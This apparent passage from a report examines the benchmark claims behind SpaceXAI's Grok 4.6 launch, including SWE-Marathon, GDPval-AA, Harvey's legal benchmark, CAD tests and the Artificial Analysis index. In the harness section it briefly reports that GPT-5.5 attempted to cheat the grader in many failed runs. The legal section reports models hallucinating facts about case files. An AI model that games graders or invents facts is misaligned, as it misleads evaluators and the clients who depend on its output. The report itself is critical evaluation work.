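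*APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) covers parts of a programmer's job that most benchmarks skip, using two sets of 100 tasks. In the integration tasks, the agent connects separate services, for example by fetching new contacts from a customer database and sending each one a welcome email. In the observability tasks, it must work out why a running system failed. It isn't given a failing test, so it has to search logs and the developers' chat messages for the cause.

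Grok 4.6 gained only 2.8 points here, and SpaceXAI did not publish separate scores for integration and observability. In the original study, Grok 4 scored 36.3% on integration but 5.7% on observability, near the bottom of the eleven models. Grok has clearly improved a lot since then, though the August tests used a different harness, so the scores are not directly comparable. Without separate scores, nobody can tell whether Grok is still weaker at diagnosing failures.

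### SWE-Marathon and the claim about long-running agents

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 jobs that they estimate would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. The jobs include writing a C compiler, which turns C code into a program a computer can run, and building a working copy of the chat service Slack. The agent has between two and ten hours, depending on the job. The median run takes 2,347 steps, compared with 824 for an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. Of the six tests, this one is closest to what SpaceXAI probably meant by "long-running".

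Grok 4.6 scored 2.5 points higher than Grok 4.5 on this test. All eight scores in SpaceXAI's chart are multiples of 1/160, which is consistent with Abundant AI running each of the 20 jobs eight times. In that case, Grok 4.5 succeeded in 47 runs and Grok 4.6 in 51. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about five points, twice the gain. Desai and colleagues caution that one or two runs per job cannot separate models that are close together. Eight would be better, but still too few to separate models that differ by only four successes.

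The 18-point gap to Claude Opus 5, however, is more than three standard errors. Four other rivals also scored more than ten points higher than Grok 4.6. One of them was Claude Opus 4.8, which Grok 4.6 beat on DeepSWE, FrontierCode, APEX-SWE and Terminal-Bench. Lower effort cannot plausibly explain such a large gap, since raising effort from high to xhigh added about one point on both CursorBench and DeepSWE.

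Grok 4.6's relative gains over Grok 4.5 were smaller on longer jobs. Its success rate rose by two thirds on Terminal-Bench, by a fifth on DeepSWE and by less than a tenth on SWE-Marathon. If the model had simply become more reliable at each step, its gains should have grown with the length of the job. Suppose a job fails as soon as one step goes wrong, and a new model raises the success rate of each step from 98% to 99%. The chance of finishing a 50-step job rises from 36% to 61%, while the chance of finishing a 200-step job rises more than sevenfold, from 1.8% to 13%. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so the effect should be weaker in practice, but gains should still be larger on longer jobs.

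SpaceXAI's claim is reasonable in some respects. SWE-Marathon grades each job pass or fail, so a compiler that falls just short scores the same as one that barely works. Grok 4.6 may have got much further than Grok 4.5 on many of the jobs without finishing them. The benchmark also has only 20 jobs, and several depend on specialised skills such as training a small language model. DeepSWE's tasks are long compared with those in most coding benchmarks, so in an ordinary sense Grok 4.6 did get better at long tasks.

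Results on Cursor's newer test, however, suggest that length is a weakness. CursorBench 3.2 consists mostly of work that fits into one session, while version 4.0 adds long-horizon problems such as investigations and managing jobs. Grok 4.6 at high effort beat GPT-5.6 Sol at max by 2.7 points on version 3.2 but trailed it by 1.3 points on version 4.0 (40.4% to 41.7%). At xhigh, it led Claude Opus 5 on version 3.2 but trailed it by 5.2 points on version 4.0 (41.4% to 46.6%). Cursor warns that small differences may mean nothing, and the kinds of task changed along with their length. Still, the results are consistent with SWE-Marathon's. Grok 4.6 handles jobs of DeepSWE's size clearly better than its predecessor did, but no published result shows an improvement on jobs that run for many hours.

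### Whether Grok 4.6 tests its own work more

SpaceXAI also reports in the announcement that it "started to see more self-testing and verification" on longer runs, but gives no figures or examples. The claim is plausible, and it matters because a model that catches its own mistakes needs less supervision.

Self-testing means the agent does something that could prove it wrong. An agent repairing the online shop's discount fault might try both a £5 voucher and a 10% code, and compare each total with a sum worked out separately. Rereading the code and declaring it correct would not count. In one APEX-SWE run, Claude Opus 4.5 checked that its files existed, then went through its own list of requirements one at a time. GPT-5.2 Codex made no such checks on a task about low stock. Its script emailed a warning about three products when there were six, and it never compared the two numbers.

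Self-testing can raise a model's score even if the model gets no better at writing code. Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 tasks right on the first attempt. If its checks expose half of the 40 failures and it repairs half of those, it finishes with 70. Kottamasu and colleagues attributed 52% of failures on the integration tasks to insufficient verification, so there was plenty of room for this kind of gain.

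Desai and colleagues found signs of weak validation in 524 of the 526 failures they classified. This doesn't show that weak validation caused the failures, because almost any failed run would have gone better with a better test. When they assigned each failure one main reason, poor self-verification accounted for only 4%.

Checking also takes time, and 31% of those failures were timeouts. In one harness, 32% of the agents' tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call. If an agent ran the same test ten times, a simple count of tests would overstate how thoroughly it had checked its work.

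SpaceXAI's own results suggest that self-testing does not explain all of the improvement. On InferenceEval, where the agent cannot check its results, Grok 4.6 still beat Grok 4.5, so at least some of the progress must have come from writing better code in the first place.

Kottamasu and colleagues measured something close to what SpaceXAI claims. On the observability tasks, 86% of Grok 4's runs ended with unchecked code edits, the highest share of any model they tested. SpaceXAI could publish the same figure for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, using the same tasks, harness and effort setting. Reviewers who did not know which model produced each run would find the last edit and judge whether the agent then did anything that could have exposed a fault in it. They would need to compare runs of similar length, because longer runs contain more actions of every kind, including tests.

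That would show that the habit exists. To test whether it raises scores, SpaceXAI could stop both models from running tests and see how much of the gap between them disappears. FrontierCode offers a third kind of evidence, because its graders run the agent's tests on the original, faulty code, where a useful test has to fail. Cognition must therefore already have data on whether Grok 4.6 writes better tests than Grok 4.5, but SpaceXAI's card includes only the overall score.

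### Harnesses and Cursor's double role

Desai and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on SWE-Marathon in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and in Terminus 2, an open harness that works with any model. The median run in Codex used twelve times as many tokens as the median run in Terminus 2. Attempts to cheat the grader accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in Terminus 2, compared with 24% in Codex.

Grok 4.6 ran in SpaceXAI's own harness, Grok Build, on FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Marathon. On SWE-Marathon, the rival models also ran in their makers' harnesses, which is a reasonable way to compare products, but not the models alone. SpaceXAI does not specify which version of Grok Build it used for Grok 4.5 and which for Grok 4.6. If Grok 4.5's scores date from July and SpaceXAI improved the harness before August, some of the apparent progress is due to the harness.

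DeepSWE avoids most of this because all its leaderboard scores come from mini-swe-agent, which Harbor describes as model-agnostic. Grok 4.6's large gain on DeepSWE is the best evidence among the six tests that the model itself improved.

Like results from different harnesses, results from different versions of a benchmark aren't comparable. In a June study by Desai and colleagues, no model scored above 30% on SWE-Marathon, including Claude Opus 4.8. SpaceXAI lists the same model at 48.8% on version 1.1, so the tasks or the settings must have changed considerably.

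Cursor has the greatest conflict of interest because it co-developed Grok 4.6, wrote CursorBench, built the harness and ran the test. The training data and the test tasks both come from people working in Cursor, so Grok may have an advantage even if no test task leaked. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it offers every major model, but Anthropic was then promoting its own Claude Fable 5, which had impressed Cursor's evaluator.

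Cursor has since published the version 4.0 results, which counts in its favour because Grok 4.6's best entry ranks 39th of 81, below several models from SpaceX's competitors. Favouritism towards Grok in general would also do little to explain the gain over Grok 4.5, which had the same advantages. Grok 4.5 may even have had an extra one, since its training included the old snapshot of Cursor's codebase. If Grok 4.6 was trained without the snapshot, the true improvement is larger than 3.2 points.

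Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used framework for building websites, runs a benchmark that was not on SpaceXAI's list. It added Grok 4.6 within a week of the launch, after requests from its community. At its default effort, the model completed 52 of 63 runs, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The project reported no result for Grok 4.5, so the benchmark supports Grok 4.6's standing among its rivals in August but does not show whether it improved on Grok 4.5.

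## Office work, legal and engineering design tests

Outside programming, Grok 4.6 improved most clearly on office work, meaning the reports, spreadsheets and slides that professionals prepare for managers or clients. Evaluators can't check this work with hidden tests, as they do with code, so most use other AI models to judge it. In August, Grok 4.6 ranked behind Claude Opus 5 and about level with Claude Fable 5 in these evaluations. On legal work, it had the highest score of the five models SpaceXAI listed but completed fewer than one task in six.

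### GDPval-AA v2 and AA-Briefcase

Artificial Analysis runs both of the main office tests. GDPval-AA v2 uses 220 tasks from a set that OpenAI published, covering 44 occupations. In one sample task in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the agent acts as sound technician for a touring band. It has to produce a one-page stage plan as a PDF, with icons for every amplifier, microphone and monitor, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Some details in the brief are easy to miss. For example, the drummer sings but doesn't use an in-ear monitor, and so needs a loudspeaker on the floor at about the ten o'clock position.

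According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the agent can run code, search the web and take up to 250 turns before it submits its files. A judge model then receives the task, any reference files and two competing submissions, labelled A and B at random, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The judge sees documents as text and as images, so layout matters. Three models from different companies share the judging.

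AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks in four invented business projects, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. The agent works offline from many source files, including chat exports, interview transcripts, spreadsheets and board papers, and produces a memo, a financial model or a slide deck. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes a rating that combines three kinds of grading. A rubric of yes-or-no checks covers whether the agent followed instructions, found requirements buried in the files and reached the right conclusions. Judges also compare pairs of submissions, once for analysis quality and once for presentation.

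Artificial Analysis describes these projects as lasting several weeks, but that time passes only in the scenario, and the agent's run is shorter. The agent does each task separately and doesn't inherit its earlier work. Grok 4.6 needed about 53 turns per task, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported at launch. That is a small fraction of the steps in a typical SWE-Marathon run. A good rating on AA-Briefcase is therefore weak evidence about jobs that run for many hours.

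### What the ratings mean

Both tests use the Elo rating system from chess, in which only the gap between two ratings is meaningful. On the usual scale, if one model is rated *d* points above another, its expected share of wins against that model is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a tie as half a win.

On GDPval-AA v2, Grok 4.6 scored 1753 and Grok 4.5 scored 1526. With a gap of 227 points, the judges should prefer Grok 4.6's files in about 79% of comparisons, since 1/(1 + 10^(−227/400)) ≈ 0.79. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1728, only 25 points below Grok 4.6, so the judges should prefer Grok 4.6's files to GPT-5.6 Sol's about 54% of the time.

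The table applies the same sum to other models in SpaceXAI's model card. Grok 4.6 ran at high effort and its rivals at max.

| Opponent | GDPval-AA v2 rating | Grok 4.6's expected share (at 1753) | AA-Briefcase rating | Grok 4.6's expected share (at 1577) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1849 | 37% | 1715 | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1741 | 52% | 1574 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1728 | 54% | 1502 | 61% |
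| Kimi K3 | 1682 | 60% | 1541 | 55% |
| Grok 4.5 | 1526 | 79% | 1313 | 82% |

These percentages assume that Artificial Analysis follows the 400-point convention, which I would call likely but unconfirmed.

A different scale would change the percentages but not the order of the models. The AA-Briefcase percentages also reflect judges' choices less directly, because Artificial Analysis turns the rubric results into simulated matches before combining them with the judges' real choices.

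The gain over Grok 4.5 is far too large to be due to chance, but the lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be. On the November leaderboard for GDPval-AA, the leading models' ratings have margins of error of roughly 20 points either way. If the August margins were similar, the margin of error on the gap between two models would be about 28 points, more than Grok 4.6's lead of 25. Artificial Analysis treated Grok 4.6 as statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and with Qwen3.8 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

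In September, Artificial Analysis changed how it calculates both sets of ratings, so August ratings can't be compared with later ones. The change lowered Claude Opus 5's GDPval-AA rating from 1849 to 1730. Comparing that new rating with Grok 4.6's August rating of 1753 would wrongly suggest that Grok 4.6 was the better model.

### How far to trust the AI judges

The best argument for this kind of judging comes from *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026), which ranked models on tests with known answers, once by accuracy and once by pairwise comparison. The two rankings agreed strongly, which is evidence against the worry that judges mostly reward style. But office files have no answer key, so nobody can run the same check on the stage plan or the board memo.

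How the ratings are calculated is a smaller concern. *Ranking Unraveled* found that Elo can rank language models inconsistently. In the version of Elo used for chess, ratings change after each game, so the order of the games affects the result. Artificial Analysis fits all the comparisons at once, so their order has no effect.

The human baseline is harder to defend. In version 2, Artificial Analysis set the work of human experts at 1000. Taken literally, Grok 4.6's rating of 1753 means that judges would prefer its work to an expert's about 99 times in 100. That is hard to believe, and it is probably based on few direct comparisons, because after an initial round Artificial Analysis mostly pairs models with similar ratings. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI at work, objected in June to both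 the AI judges and the unclear human rating. Since September, Artificial Analysis has tied the scale to a DeepSeek model instead. The ratings are useful for comparing models with each other, but I wouldn't use them to compare models with people.

On AA-Briefcase, the models that apply the rubric can also miss invented facts because they see only the finished file, not the sources it cites. Artificial Analysis instructs them to check that a citation is present, specific and well formed, not that the source supports it, so a made-up reference in the right format could pass.

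Favouritism is a more obvious risk, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol compete in these tests and have also been on the judging panels since September. The panels include no Grok model, so any bias towards a judge's own family would more likely hurt Grok than help it. Artificial Analysis looked for this bias on a related legal test and found very little.

The choice of tasks probably matters more. AA-Briefcase's 91 tasks come from only four projects, so a model that suits one project gains on every task in it. The published margins of about ten points can't show how the models would rank on four different projects.

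### APEX-Agents and OfficeQA Pro

APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, also supports the finding that Grok 4.6 improved, and it doesn't use pairwise judging. It covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The agent works across documents, spreadsheets, email and chat, and succeeds only if it meets every criterion that experts wrote for the task. Grok 4.6 scored 57.5%, up from 47.1% for Grok 4.5.

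The public version of APEX-Agents has 480 tasks. If Mercor ran each task once, the standard error of the 10.4-point gain is about 3.2 points, even on the cautious assumption that the two models took different tasks, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. Grok 4.6's rank is much less certain, because Claude Opus 5 (60.6%), Claude Fable 5 (59.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (56.7%) all scored within about three points of it.

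OfficeQA Pro, from the data company Databricks, tests models on questions about realistic workplace documents. Grok 4.6 came first with 63.2%, ahead of Opus 5 and Fable 5, both at 60.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.2%. SpaceXAI listed only those four models, so the results don't show whether Grok 4.6 improved on Grok 4.5.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. In its tasks, an AI agent reads a client's files and drafts the document a lawyer would need. Xira describes Harvey's sample task, a fictional $458 million takeover of a software company. The agent must search eight major contracts and other papers for clauses that take effect when the company changes hands, assess the risk to the deal, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the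 files.

A task counts as passed only if the work meets every criterion. According to Clawdbytes (2026), Harvey reasons that a memo that is 80% right is useless if the missing 20% could make the deal fail.

The testing company Vals AI ran the models on 120 private tasks. The scores below are the corrected scores SpaceXAI published on 17 August, five days after launch.

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
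| Grok 4.6 | 15.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.5% |

Every score is low mainly because the rubrics are long, typically with about 55 criteria. If a model met each criterion 94% of the time and its misses were independent, it would meet all 55 only 3% of the time (0.94^55). To pass half the tasks, it would need to meet each criterion 98.7% of the time. Real misses cluster in the harder tasks, which raises the pass rate somewhat. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that, on a separate version of the test, Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria and passed 14.2% of the tasks. Thirteen of the 28 models passed none.

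Faults in the test also held scores down. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports that Harvey later removed 17 criteria that no agent could satisfy. If each belonged to a different task, 14% of the tasks were impossible to pass. The August scores almost certainly come from the unrepaired version. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led on the repaired version with 27.1%, and Grok 4.7 scored 18.3%.

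Grok 4.6's first place is uncertain. Its score equals 19 tasks out of 120, compared with 15.5 for Grok 4.5 and 14 for Opus 5 (half-tasks are possible because Vals AI averages two judges' verdicts). With so few tasks, both gaps are smaller than their standard errors, which are more than four points if the models' results are again treated as independent.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 2.5%

The gap between Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol is too wide to be due to chance. Harvey (2026) published the same 2.5% in July, so the low score isn't an error by SpaceXAI. Harvey published it alongside a score of 92.7% on BigLaw Bench, its older, less strictly graded legal test. Harvey named some weak areas, such as regulatory advice and structuring transactions, but did not explain the low score.

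Part of the explanation is that all-pass grading magnifies small differences in the share of criteria met. On Artificial Analysis' version in July, Claude Sonnet 5 met 90.1% of the criteria, only 3.5 percentage points less than Fable 5, but passed about a third as many tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol may have missed only a few more criteria per task than its rivals.

Working habits may explain what GPT-5.6 Sol missed. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) examines how earlier models went about these tasks. GPT-5.5, which scored 2.1%, spent more of its effort searching documents than any other model family. Claude Opus 4.7, which led with 7.1%, more often checked and revised its drafts. Across all the models, runs that revised a draft after checking it scored 1.5 points higher on average. GPT-5.6 Sol may have inherited its predecessor's habits, but Harvey has not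 reported testing that.

Another possibility is that OpenAI's models tend to omit information when other models would invent it. The criteria mostly reward a memo for what it contains, so a long draft that covers everything can pass despite some false statements. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* changed this by giving zero on any task where the response contains a material hallucination, meaning a false statement about the case files that would mislead the reader on a substantive point. OpenAI's models then took the top three places. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.06 such errors per task, while Grok 4.7 averaged 0.74 and scored 9.4%.

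Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Grok 4.6 is among the leading entries on that later board, so this is evidence about their successors. It still gives a law firm good reason to be wary of the 15.8%, because if Grok 4.6 invented facts about as often as Grok 4.7 did, some of its 19 passes would have misled a client.

### Circuits, parts and 3D models

SpaceXAI also reported five engineering design tests, most of them from small companies that build design software. In computer-aided design (CAD), an engineer defines a part by its exact geometry. A parametric design also links the dimensions, so that changing one updates the rest.

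| Benchmark | What earns marks | Run by | Grok 4.5, high | Grok 4.6, high | Grok 4.6, xhigh | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEBench | Circuits that are physically correct and work | Atopile | 50.9% | 53.0% | 60.0% | Claude Opus 5, 61.6% |
| 3DCodeBench | Code that runs and produces the right shape | No outside evaluator named | 49.8% | 54.0% | not reported | Claude Opus 5, 49.9% |
| PartBench | Mechanical parts with the right geometry, fit to manufacture | Normal Factory | not reported | not reported | 58.5% | Claude Fable 5, 59.9% |
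| CADGenBench | CAD models that run and have the right geometry | Mecado | 33.2% | 40.9% | not reported | GPT-5.6 Sol, 37.1% |
| CADBench | Parametric designs and 3D models | gNucleus | 83.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | Claude Opus 5, 90.6% |

EEBench is the only one of the five tests about electronics. Grok 4.6 at xhigh effort beat Grok 4.5 by nine points, but the gain was only 2.1 points when both models ran at the same effort. The rest came from the extra effort. On the coding tests, moving from high to xhigh added only about one point, so designing a circuit may benefit more from extra reasoning than repairing code does.

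The other four tests are about geometry. On the three that include Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 scored four to eight points higher than it at equal effort. How far these gains carry over to an engineer's own parts depends on how closely SpaceXAI's training environments for computer-aided design resembled the tests, which the company has not disclosed.

The card also gives neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error for any of the five tests, so readers can't tell from it whether a lead of three or four points reflects a real difference. The rival models also differ from test to test. 3DCodeBench, where Grok 4.6 has its largest lead, includes no OpenAI model, and CADGenBench leaves out Claude Fable 5.

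None of these results settles SpaceXAI's claim that Grok 4.6 writes better first drafts of visual applications. Putting a bracket's holes in the right places is a very different task from making a web page that people find clear and pleasant to use. The agents could also run and revise their code before submitting it, so the scores reflect finished work instead of first drafts. The AA-Briefcase presentation scores are somewhat more relevant because the judges consider appearance, but they assess documents and slides instead of interactive applications.

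A direct test would give several models the same brief for an interactive page, stop each after its first attempt, and ask people to use the pages and choose between them without knowing which model made which. Artificial Analysis runs a similar test, AA-3D, in which models build interactive 3D scenes from a written brief and blind votes decide the ratings. However, its agents aren't limited to a first draft. SpaceXAI's model card contains no test of this kind.

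## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the claim to be number one

Grok 4.6 shared third place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August 2026, two points behind Claude Opus 5. Elon Musk called it "objectively #1" the same day, but he was counting speed and cost as well as intelligence. By December its score on the index had dropped from 61 to 31 because Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the tests with harder ones.

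### How version 4.1.1 combined nine evaluations

The index is a weighted average of scores on nine tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights in June with version 4.1, which it described as a shift towards agentic work. Version 4.1.1 followed on 6 August, six days before Grok 4.6. It kept the same tests, and the announcement mentions no change to the weights.

The table shows how Grok 4.6 reached its score. Artificial Analysis published the first three results at launch. The others come from the December version of its page on the model, which mostly reports results at xhigh effort. AA-Omniscience has two rows because its two scores count separately.

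| Evaluation | What it tests | Weight | Grok 4.6 | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office work | 20% | 1753 (counted as 62.7%) | 12.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks at a command line | 16% | 88.4% | 14.1 |
| τ³-Banking | Customer service at a bank | 14% | 50.7% | 7.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 12% | 44.1% | 5.3 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Knowledge of facts | 8% | 46.2% | 3.7 |
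| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8% | 53.0% | 4.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 6% | 93.5% | 5.6 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 6% | 81.0% | 4.9 |
| CritPt | Physics research problems | 6% | 19.7% | 1.2 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Not inventing answers | 4% | 60.3% | 2.4 |

GDPval-AA produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage, so the rating needs converting first. According to Artificial Analysis' August home page, the formula is (Elo − 500)/2000, which turns 1753 into 0.627.

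The points add up to 61, which matches the published score. The match is partly luck, because the table mixes effort levels and Artificial Analysis has since revised two of the tests. But it suggests that the June weights still applied in August.

The first three tests, in which a model works as an agent, carry half the index's weight and supplied 34 of Grok 4.6's 61 points. SpaceXAI had trained Grok 4.6 mainly for this kind of work, so the index suited it better than one built on exam questions would have.

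### What a gap of one or two points means

The top scores in the August ranking were close, with Claude Opus 5 at 63, Claude Fable 5 at 62, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 61. *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, also lists Kimi K3 at 60. Grok 4.5 scored 56, and Grok 4.3, which ranked 17th on the index in May, was 23 points behind Grok 4.6.

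With these weights, a model gains one index point for every 100 Elo points on GDPval-AA, about 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 or about 7 on τ³-Banking. Opus 5's 96-point lead over Grok 4.6 on GDPval-AA therefore accounts for roughly half of its lead on the index. GPQA Diamond can hardly separate the leading models, since a perfect score would have added only 0.4 points to Grok 4.6's total.

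Rounding alone makes a one-point gap hard to read. Models listed at 61 and 62 might be almost level or almost two points apart.

Scores also depend on how the tests are graded. In version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the models that grade three of the tests and updated τ³-Banking. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points without any change to the model itself, more than the gap between Grok 4.6 and first place.

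Scores had also risen over the summer. On 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 60, GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, Kimi K3 at 57 and Grok 4.5 at 54. By 12 August, each score was two or three points higher. The patch seems too small to explain the whole rise, so there were probably other revisions in between. Comparing Grok 4.6's August score with GPT-5.6 Sol's July score would therefore give Grok 4.6 a false two-point lead.

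Grok 4.6's five-point gain over Grok 4.5 is large enough to take seriously, especially since many other tests also show a gain. The index can't establish how Grok 4.6 ranks against GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Opus 5's two-point lead over Grok 4.6 would be weak evidence by itself, but Opus 5 also beat Grok 4.6 on most of the separate tests in SpaceXAI's model card.

### τ³-Banking: customer service with tools

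τ³-Banking comes from Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. The model deals with a bank's customer over several turns and uses tools to act on the account. In an invented example, a customer reports a lost card and wants the replacement sent to a new address. The agent has to establish who the customer is, block the card, and find out whether the bank's rules allow a change of address on the same day. A polite conversation that ends with the wrong change to the account is a failure.

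Grok 4.6 scored 50.7%, the second-best result in August, just behind Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%. Artificial Analysis was right to call this a strong result relative to other models. But Grok 4.6 still failed about half the tasks, so a bank would have been unwise to let it handle customers unsupervised.

The December page gives a lower score, 43.3%, apparently for xhigh effort. The extra reasoning may have lowered the score, or the difference may come from chance or a later change to the test. A drop of that size would lower a model's score on the August index by a full point, which is the gap between Grok 4.6 and Fable 5.

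### Terminal-Bench 2.1 was nearly solved

Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, level with the leading models, but 26.0% on the harder successor, Terminal-Bench 3.0. Different organisations ran the two tests, so the harness may account for some of the difference, but most of it must come from the tasks.

The easier test could not show how far apart the models were. On version 3.0, Opus 5 scored 43.5%, 17.5 points more than Grok 4.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.6%. If Artificial Analysis had used version 3.0 in August at the same 16% weight, and assuming the three models had scored the same on version 2.1, Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 on the index would have grown by 2.8 points, to almost five. GPT-5.6 Sol would have led Grok 4.6 by more than a point instead of tying with it.

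Grok 4.6 tied OpenAI's flagship on the index as it then stood, but the tie depended on a test where the best models were already scoring near the maximum.

### What Musk claimed

Musk wrote on X on 12 August that "Grok 4.6 is objectively #1 when considering intelligence, speed & cost." *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6. Musk Calls it "Objectively #1" In AI* (Terzo, 2026) quotes and links to the post. Yicai (第一财经) reported the same three criteria. Musk was not referring to the Intelligence Index or any other single benchmark.

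That makes the claim hard to test. To rank models on three criteria, someone has to decide how much speed or money a point of intelligence is worth, and Musk didn't say. No weighting is objectively correct, so a firm that runs millions of routine requests and a laboratory with one very hard problem could reasonably choose different models.

The best support for Musk's claim to be number one is that Artificial Analysis places Grok 4.6 on its Pareto frontier of intelligence and cost per task. A model is on the frontier if no other model beats it on one measure without being worse on the other. Reaching the frontier is an achievement, but several models can be on it at once. Opus 5 was also on it, because the model with the highest score always is, whatever it costs.

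The investor Gavin Baker went further and called Grok 4.6 "Pareto dominant" compared with Fable 5, according to Terzo. That would require Grok 4.6 to be at least as good on every measure, but it scored a point lower on the index, coming close to Fable 5 for much less money.

Musk more or less conceded this three days later, on 15 August, when he wrote that Fable 5 was "smarter overall" and Grok 4.6 "much faster and lower cost", according to Basenor's *Grok 4.6 vs 4.7*. I find that a much better summary than the launch-day post.

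He also made narrower claims that can be checked:

- At launch he emphasised that Grok 4.6 was first on GDPval-AA v2, according to 华尔街见闻's *SpaceXAI新“杀器”*, from a Chinese financial news site. It was second. Opus 5 was 96 points ahead.
- On 20 August he shared a post showing Grok 4.6 tied with Opus 5 at 59 on the Agentic Index, which Artificial Analysis publishes separately for agent work (24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026)). This was a joint first place on one kind of work, and the strongest of the three claims.
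- On 21 August he announced first place on CursorBench at xhigh effort. The scores in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) bear him out, but the lead over Fable 5 was only 0.3 points, on Cursor's own test.

### The missing column for Claude Opus 5

SpaceXAI's launch table compares Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on ten benchmarks. Grok 4.6 has the best score on GDPval-AA v2, AA-Briefcase and Harvey's legal benchmark, but trails at least one rival on the other seven. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) noted at the time that it had not beaten its competitors on every test.

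The table has no column for Opus 5, but SpaceXAI's model card, dated the same day, gives Opus 5's scores on most of the same tests. With those scores included, Grok 4.6 loses two of its three leads, on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase. Its remaining lead, on the legal benchmark, is small enough to be chance.

Opus 5 beats Grok 4.6 in nine of the ten rows. The margin is negligible on CursorBench (70.0% to 69.9%) but 17.5 points on Terminal-Bench 3.0.

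Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 5 first on the index when it published the model's results on 24 July, nearly three weeks before Grok 4.6 launched. SpaceXAI may have decided to show one model per competitor and chosen Fable 5 as Anthropic's flagship, but leaving out the top-ranked model made Grok 4.6 look closer to the front than it was. To SpaceXAI's credit, anyone can see this from the model card. The card also includes several tests outside the launch table on which Grok 4.6 beat Opus 5, such as OfficeQA Pro and three of the four 3D design benchmarks.

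### Musk's later comparisons

Musk became more cautious as the next models approached. In August he predicted that Grok 4.7 would exceed every current model. On 14 September, a week before its release, he put it roughly level with Opus 5 and below Opus 5.1, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). He thought Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable.

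By 10 November, Musk was saying that the unreleased Grok 4.8 would be "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that he expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within months. These remarks concern later models, so they don't show where Grok 4.6 stood in August, but they do show that Musk repeatedly postponed SpaceXAI's predicted lead to a version not yet released.

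### Why 61 became 31

On 1 December, Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.6 a score of 31 on version 5.0.2 of its index, against a median of 44 for comparable models, and marked it as deprecated.

Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in stages. Version 4.2, introduced on 4 September (Artificial Analysis, 2026), dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly reached its ceiling. It also raised the share of the index based on private questions or answers from 20% to 40%, to make it harder for developers to train for the test. Version 4.3 left out τ³-Banking and used Terminal-Bench 4.0, as Artificial Analysis' table of weights shows.

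Version 5 went further. The weights below are from Artificial Analysis' methodology for version 5.0.1, one minor revision earlier, and the scores are for Grok 4.6 at xhigh effort.

| Evaluation | Weight | Grok 4.6 | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 1538 (counted as 51.9%) | 7.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 19.8% | 3.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 2.9% | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 46.2% | 4.6 |
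| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40.0% | 4.0 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 21.5% | 2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 10% | 17.2% | 1.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 67.0% | 3.4 |
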